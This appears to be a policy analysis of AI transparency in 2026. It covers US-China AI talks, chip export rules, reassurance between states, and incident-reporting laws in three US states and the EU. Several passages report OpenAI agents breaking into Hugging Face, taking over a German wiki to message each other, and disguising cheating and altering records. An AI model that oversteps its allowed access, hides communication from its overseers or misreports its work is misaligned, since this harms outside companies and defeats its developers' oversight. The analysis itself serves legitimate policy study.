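Trump and Xi decided to hold talks two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, so the intrusion cannot have prompted that decision. The plan for a September meeting was also in place before OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed the plan from Reuters on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission.

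Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that high-level concern about AI had grown in both countries after Anthropic announced the model. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) says that by September fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. These are journalists' and analysts' judgements. The officials they and others quote speak of shared risks and avoiding misunderstandings, but do not name Mythos Preview or any other model as the reason for the talks.

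The intrusion may have influenced what the Americans proposed once the talks were going ahead. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the American side planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Both dangers are close to those that Mythos Preview and the intrusion had made visible, and an alert system for incidents is a natural proposal two months after a famous incident. A draft of the proposal from before July would rule out this explanation.

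Trade bargaining explains some of the same facts. Fudan University in Shanghai expected the AI talks to lean towards trade because the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating them. In September, a trade truce due to expire on 10 November, not AI, topped the agenda in New York, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's suspension of its export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, was due to end on the same day. The governments have since extended the truce to 10 January 2027, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Leaders who want a summit to look successful have a reason to announce an AI hotline, which requires them to give up almost nothing.

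The trade explanation is incomplete, though, because the United States was not simply offering looser chip export controls in exchange for cooperation on safety. The American trade representative kept those controls out of the September talks, although Stanciuc describes them as the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. The two governments had also discussed AI under Biden, long before Mythos Preview, so dialogue might well have resumed in 2026 without any alarming event. At most, the evidence indicates that Mythos Preview made the subject more urgent and that the intrusion probably helped turn a vague promise of talks into a proposal about incidents.

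### Chip controls in the week of the summit

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips in a rule that took effect three days later, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that companies now need a licence to use these chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Previously, a Chinese developer that could not import the best American chips could rent time on them in another country.

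In the same interview, Bessent praised the military agreement and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The September talks also took place amid rivalry over AI. Twelve days before Bessent proposed the alert system, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, and China called the charge groundless.

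Talks and competition between the United States and China therefore both increased in 2026, but one did not necessarily cause the other. A government convinced that AI is powerful has more reason both to prevent accidents and to stay ahead, and Mythos Preview and the intrusion could have strengthened both motives. The United States began controlling chip exports to China years before either event, and the new rule closed a gap that officials had known about for some time. The rule came within days of allegations of Chinese spying around the chipmaker Nvidia, but the department is unlikely to have drafted it that quickly.

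The rule could slow China's side of the race. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to rented chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). A bigger lead would give American companies more room for caution, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but they would have to choose to use it that way. Bessent's remarks suggest that the government would rather they used it to stay ahead. Asia Times describes a consensus in China that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

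The restrictions may also make Chinese AI harder for American officials to monitor. The owner of a rented data centre knows roughly how much computing power a customer uses, and a government can ask the owner for that information. If Moonshot moves its work to Chinese chips in Chinese data centres, the officials will have to rely on spies and satellites. Releases a year apart would also give them fewer chances to see what Chinese models can do.

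### Why hidden progress may be more dangerous between states

A government may fear that a rival threatens its country's survival, which is a graver concern than the customers a company may lose by underestimating a competitor. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how foreign governments might react if they believed that the United States was about to build AI powerful enough to overwhelm them. Patell and Guest are not sure that such AI is possible, but a government that believed this might start a preventive war, even at the risk of a nuclear one, or develop its own AI more recklessly to keep up. Researchers disagree widely about how likely such a war is.

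Sabotage is a less drastic option. A government could hack a rival's training run or damage its data centres, and some strategists hope the threat of such attacks would deter any country from trying to build superintelligence alone. This requires each side to know roughly how close the other is. A government that misjudges this could act after its rival already has the system, or attack a harmless project and start the conflict the threat was meant to prevent.

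A foreign intelligence service could easily have misjudged American AI companies in 2026. If it had judged them by their public models, it would have missed Mythos Preview in March and OpenAI's unreleased prototype in early July. Watching data centres instead could have led it to mistake harmless work for a dangerous training run, since the two look alike from outside.

Fear of sabotage can lead to more secrecy. A government that expects an attack on its largest data centre has good reason to spread the work across several smaller ones and say less about it. Its rival, knowing even less about the work, then has more reason to assume the worst.

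### What a state could show to reassure others

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They call this strategy restraint. It differs from slowing down, since a country could promise not to conquer anyone while developing AI as fast as possible.

They identify two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. The first is that a state may behave well today only because others are strong enough to punish it, and powerful AI could change that. The second is that governments change, so a president's sincere promise is weak evidence of what the next president will do. Overwhelming power might also change the president who made the promise.

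The table sets out the main ways in which a state could try to make its promise believable, with the weakness of each.

| Signal | Why others might believe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Breaking it would damage the country's reputation | Voters may not mind, and a dominant state could ignore foreign anger |
| Cost that the state pays whatever it does later | Only a sincere state would seem willing to pay | An aggressive state would pay too, to gain time |
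| Deposit that the state loses if it breaks the promise | Keeping the promise gets the money back | The deposit would have to be worth more than dominating the world |
| AI that cannot or will not help to attack other countries | The state could not break the promise even if it wanted to | Nobody can yet build such AI reliably, and rivals would have to check it |

The last of these would be the most convincing, but other governments would have to be sure that the American systems they had heard about were harmless and that there were no powerful ones they had not heard about. Patell and Guest think that ruling out secret data centres might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. As with missiles, inspections that thorough could expose secrets that the inspected country has good reasons to keep. The guarantee would also have to hold for each new generation of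 models, including those that AI systems help to build.

However, a promise can do some good without being perfectly believable. A foreign government would be in danger only if AI could provide overwhelming power, the United States were on track to build it, and the United States would then use it against that country. Suppose the government puts these chances at 60, 50 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the ones before it hold. The overall danger is then 18 per cent, and the government would attack if its threshold for doing so were 15 per cent. If years of diplomacy lowered the last figure from 60 to 45 per cent, the danger would fall to 13.5 per cent and the government would not attack.

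By this standard, the talks of 2026 achieved little directly. The military agreement is a promise that nobody can check, and Patell and Guest describe private assurances between diplomats as "cheap talk". But they also think regular meetings can give governments contacts they later use to negotiate something stronger. The planned exchange on testing methods may prove the most useful part, because any future deal would need tests of AI systems that both sides accept, though the exchange would not help either side find a system the other was hiding.

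### When a visible lead provokes

Openness can also make things worse if what it reveals is frightening. Suppose an American company demonstrates a startling new model to the world just after the government in our example has decided not to attack. If this raises the chance that the United States is on track from 50 to 80 per cent, the overall danger rises to 21.6 per cent, and the government attacks after all. To prevent this, diplomacy would have to reduce the last figure to about 31 per cent. Building that much trust could take decades, far longer than it takes to launch a model.

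In the Intelligence Rising games, teams that were behind sometimes attacked after learning how far ahead the leader was. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba a year after the Americans made their lead public. Neither example proves that China would react this way to an American breakthrough, but both suggest that openness can be at least as dangerous as secrecy. Openness helps most when a rival is less advanced than people fear, as the Soviet Union was in 1960. When the rival really is far ahead, proof of its lead may provoke a nervous government.

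Governments may also read a company's demonstration as a sign of what the state behind it can do. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American power, although DeepMind is based in London. Anthropic made this reading easier when it announced Mythos Preview and called for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead.

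Warnings can raise the same suspicion. In his September essay, Amodei calls for a slowdown but also says a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Amodei wants everyone to slow down while America is ahead. American officials have a similar reason to doubt Xi's calls for human control, since the country that is behind gains most if the one ahead accepts limits. Lim and Kok note that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up.

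An admission of failure should be more believable than a boast, because it hurts the speaker. But a reader in Beijing could take the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion either as an embarrassing admission or as a boast about what hundreds of American agents can do to a company's servers without being told to.

The talks can look like spying. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in China whom Chow quotes, defended them in July as a way to learn how China was developing AI and where it had succeeded or failed. She asked whether the United States wanted to cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Public remarks like hers give Chinese negotiators a good reason to say as little as possible.

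## Rules that decide who is told: the public, regulators, evaluators or rivals

The US and Chinese governments each decide how much to tell the other about AI. Lawmakers can require companies to disclose information and choose who receives it, as three American states and the European Union have done for frontier developers. Other arrangements, some in use and some only proposed, share information with outside evaluators, people who can defend against a danger, or competitors.

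### What the four laws require

California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act applies to models trained with a tenth as much computing power as the state laws require. The table is based mainly on a comparison by METR (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations used in training | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
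| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office of the European Commission |
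| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to California's | 3 per cent of yearly sales |

Even for a company with revenue of only $500 million, the level above which most of the state duties begin, the European maximum would be $15 million.

In all three states, a large developer must publish a summary of a new model's catastrophic risks by the time it makes the model available to outsiders. In Europe, most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. They send the AI Office a detailed report before putting a model on the market, and publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

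The state laws also cover internal use, but only officials see what developers report. Large developers must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that such a duty can reward a company for assessing less, unless the law sets a minimum standard for assessments. The states' power to fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework limits this problem only partly, because the developer writes the framework.

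Incident reports cover unreleased models too. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition of a critical safety incident as California does. Any of these counts:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's trained parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
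- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

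The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and whether the company was using the model internally. Freedom-of-information laws do not apply to it. Officials may pass individual reports to other parts of government, including the governor and legislature in California and Illinois. Beyond that, each state will produce only an annual summary of anonymous, combined information, beginning in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If very few incidents meet the definition, these summaries may contain almost nothing.

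Companies must report much more under the European code. They have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must explain the causes and their response, send updates at least every four weeks, and finish reporting within 60 days of resolving the incident. But this information also goes to the regulator rather than the public.

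### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only California's law was in force among the three state laws. The result would have been the same under the other two, since they use the same definition. Nobody died or was injured, so only the clause on deception could apply.

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the intrusion might meet each part of this clause, but that it was far from clear that it met them all. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but nothing public showed that they had tried to hide it. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill, not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The most doubtful part was whether a break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage showed a materially increased risk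 of catastrophe.

The case for a duty to report became stronger in August, when METR and Redwood provided much better evidence of deception by describing agents that tried to disguise their cheating and alter records. Officials who shared Ajeya Cotra's view of how close the incident came to an AI takeover would also see an increased risk. OpenAI's lawyers could still reply that stealing a limited amount of data falls far short of killing 50 people.

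METR and Redwood published these findings on 26 August, after both reporting deadlines would have passed. OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July, so the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's 15-day deadline on 4 August. The duty to report therefore depended on facts that OpenAI could establish only by investigating. Arnold and Llerena argue that reports should help to establish such facts, and that the duty to report should not depend on a company already knowing them.

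New York and Illinois try to prevent companies from waiting too long to report incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's deadline rests on a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it is certain. This could matter when knowledge is scattered within a company, as it was at OpenAI before the intrusion. A court might have to decide whether a company has learned something that only one of its teams knows.

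Whether European law required OpenAI to report the break-in is disputed. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before they reach the market, and nearly all the agents ran on an unreleased model. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and it had gone on public sale two days earlier. The act separately exempts research and testing, though not real-world testing. MLex (2026) reports that nobody knows how this exemption applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. If the act does apply and the intrusion counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had until 25 July to report it under the code.

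According to Foo (2026), an official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents privately before going public. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, says the AI Office later found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

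OpenAI has also filed a European incident report about the German wiki that its agents took over and used to exchange messages. That incident did far less damage than the one at Hugging Face and seems very unlikely to have met the American definition. The act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the takeover happened in the spring, and that the Commission's spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent the report.

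### How the American thresholds became so high

New York's legislature first passed a much broader law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a company would have had to disclose a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of its technical controls, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

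The sponsor, Alex Bores, says this version would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. He blames the change on lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Booth quotes him as saying that the final law "allows companies to hide events like this". The texts support his main point, though he has an interest in defending his own bill. An agent that broke into another company fits the original wording far more easily than the final wording.

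Some of the narrowing came from California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that New York replaced much of its text with California's in the final negotiations. California's legislators had already weakened their own bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They limited some incident categories to events that actually cause harm, dropped compulsory outside audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential.

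Three of the opponents, trade groups whose letter the committee reproduced, feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal the confidential summaries. They also objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, and that a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted the law to cover risky models from small companies too, and gave DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model.

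The worry about theft is serious in an AI race, because a leaked summary could show rivals what a company has not released. That justifies protecting the reports well, but not exempting incidents in which nobody has been hurt yet. The complaint about time is weaker, because the first report needs only a few sentences and the company can amend it later.

Anthropic supported the California bill, partly on the grounds that without a common rule, companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. A common rule removes that temptation for the companies it covers. Anthropic said it already followed most of these practices, so it had less to lose than some other companies.

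### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator can look for problems without waiting for an incident that meets a legal definition. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

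OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

Standing access for evaluators should lead to better investigations than the six-day one that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Evaluators who already knew OpenAI's systems might have understood the warning signs in May, when OpenAI's own staff saw only parts of the problem.

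Redactions keep trade secrets from rivals, which reduces the risk of pursuit, and they do little harm to a report on last year's safety practices. Delays are more damaging if the evaluator is supposed to check that a company has paused training, because every week of waiting adds to the detection lag. A better agreement for this purpose would let the company keep secret how its models work, but not whether a particular training run has stopped.

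Because METR works in both companies, it could, if both agreed, tell each whether the other had kept a promise to slow down, without passing on scores or methods. But METR would then hold the secrets of two fierce competitors, and a single leak could end the arrangement.

Evaluators have a weak legal position. California removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, and the committee notes that outside testers and auditors are therefore not covered. They depend on their agreements with the companies. Employees may be better protected in Illinois. According to METR's comparison, one provision there does not specify whom an employee may tell, so it may protect someone who goes to the press.

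From 2028, Illinois will also give independent auditors a legal right to see whatever they reasonably need. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the law the first in the country to require such audits. The auditors will have firmer rights than the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI but a much narrower job, because they will check whether a company followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

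### Warning defenders first

Security researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair before publishing. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed something similar for AI in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). Developers and outside researchers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities to a central coordinator, who would pass the important reports to government agencies and companies able to prepare a defence.

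AI Frontiers proposes an "adaptation buffer" between a capability's first appearance inside a company and its public release. During this time, security firms could use the newest models to find and fix flaws before attackers got the same tools. Under the proposal, the government would also learn more about companies' best internal models and test them earlier, while keeping the information from competitors.

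Project Glasswing already did some of this for Claude Mythos Preview, but Anthropic chose who took part. A public coordinator could include defenders who matter to society but not to Anthropic's business. It could not easily exclude rivals, because Google and Microsoft make much of the software that needs repairing. It could describe the flaws without naming the company whose model found them, but few companies have such a model, so Google could probably guess which one it was.

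In Ding's model, adding a confidential channel greatly reduced pursuit and made accidents less likely. In practice, the benefit would depend on whether recipients could act on the reports. Arnold and Llerena worry about information sitting in a state agency with little authority, and find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of reports on internal use. New York lets its officials pass these reports to other agencies, while the Illinois text explicitly permits this only for incident reports. Arnold and Llerena also want American and European regulators to share information under confidentiality agreements, which the AI Act allows.

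However, they do not want everything to be confidential. Much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face intrusion came from people outside government discussing it in public, including employees of OpenAI's competitors. A coordinator who told only defenders would have lost their help and left voters with nothing to react to.

### Telling rivals on purpose

A more radical 2026 proposal, called internal model transparency, would require a company that uses a new model internally to let researchers at rival companies use it too. The proposal aims to make it less profitable to build AI that speeds up AI research.

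Suppose two companies each make 10 units of progress a year, and one builds a coding model that raises its own progress to 15. After a year it is 5 units ahead, and it can use that lead to build an even better model. If it must share the coding model, both companies make 15 units and the lead disappears, although only one paid for the work. Each company would then prefer to let the other build such tools and to spend its own money on something it can keep, such as better data.

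This example also shows the main drawback. If the company builds the model anyway, total progress rises from 25 units to 30, because the laggard now has the better tool. Progress slows only if companies invest less because they expect to share. The proposal's author concedes that the rule would probably speed up AI progress in the short term and bring lagging companies back into the race, which would make it harder to agree on a slowdown later. Companies would also keep building coding models to sell, since these bring in a lot of revenue.

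Closer competition could also lead companies to take more risks. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, rivals take the greatest risks when they are nearly level and a small lead decides the race. Internal model transparency would keep companies nearly level, so it would make the race safer only if the smaller reward for automating research outweighed the added risk-taking.

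Rivals might find flaws that the developer missed. If safety researchers at Anthropic or Google had been able to use OpenAI's unreleased model, they might have noticed its behaviour before it attacked Hugging Face. But each company with access would be another place from which somebody could steal or misuse the model.

The proposal could begin with American companies alone, but Chinese ones would then be free to automate their research while the United States gave up some of its lead. The author thinks China might join, because followers gain most, and that checking compliance would be easier than monitoring data centres. Each side would only need to confirm that it could use the same models as the other side's researchers. But a company could serve a weakened version, charge an absurd price or hide its best model. Testing a shared model is fairly easy, but proving that a rival has no better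 one requires much of the intrusive monitoring that the proposal is supposed to avoid.

*AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would go further. Under its "total research transparency", developers would immediately publish every new method for building AI. Nobody could gain a lasting lead from a secret idea, and researchers everywhere could work on making the same methods safe.

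Publishing research improvements would help laggards and groups outside any agreement catch up even faster than internal model transparency would. *AI 2040* therefore combines openness with an international deal to control data centres and training. Without those controls, each published improvement would let someone build a dangerous model with fewer chips. Even with them, the limit on computing power might have to fall as methods improved. Monitors would also have to check whether thousands of researchers were withholding ideas, which is much harder than counting chips.

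### The designs compared

The effects in this table are judgements, since most of the designs are either new or untried.

| Design | Who learns what | Political will | Pursuit | Checking restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reports at release | The public learns about the risks of a model that is going on sale | Some, but late | Little more than the release itself causes | None, because unreleased models stay hidden |
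| State reports on incidents and internal use | Officials get short confidential reports, and the public gets combined information | Little among voters | Low unless reports leak | Little, because companies need not report when training starts or stops |
| European incident reports | The AI Office learns about causes and remedies | Little among voters unless the Commission opens a public investigation | Low unless reports leak | Little, though the Commission can demand more |
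| Evaluators with inside access | Evaluators see internal models, and the public reads redacted reports | Moderate | Low if redactions work | Potentially good, if evaluators can quickly confirm what a company is training |
| Coordinated disclosure | Government and defenders learn about dangerous capabilities | Little among voters | Low, but higher if the defenders are also rivals | None |
| Internal model transparency | Rivals can use each other's internal models | Little | Less reason to automate research, but laggards catch up | Some, but a company could hide its best model |
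| Total research transparency | Everyone learns every new method | Some, mainly through experts | No advantage from secret methods, but laggards catch up fastest | Depends on monitoring data centres as well |
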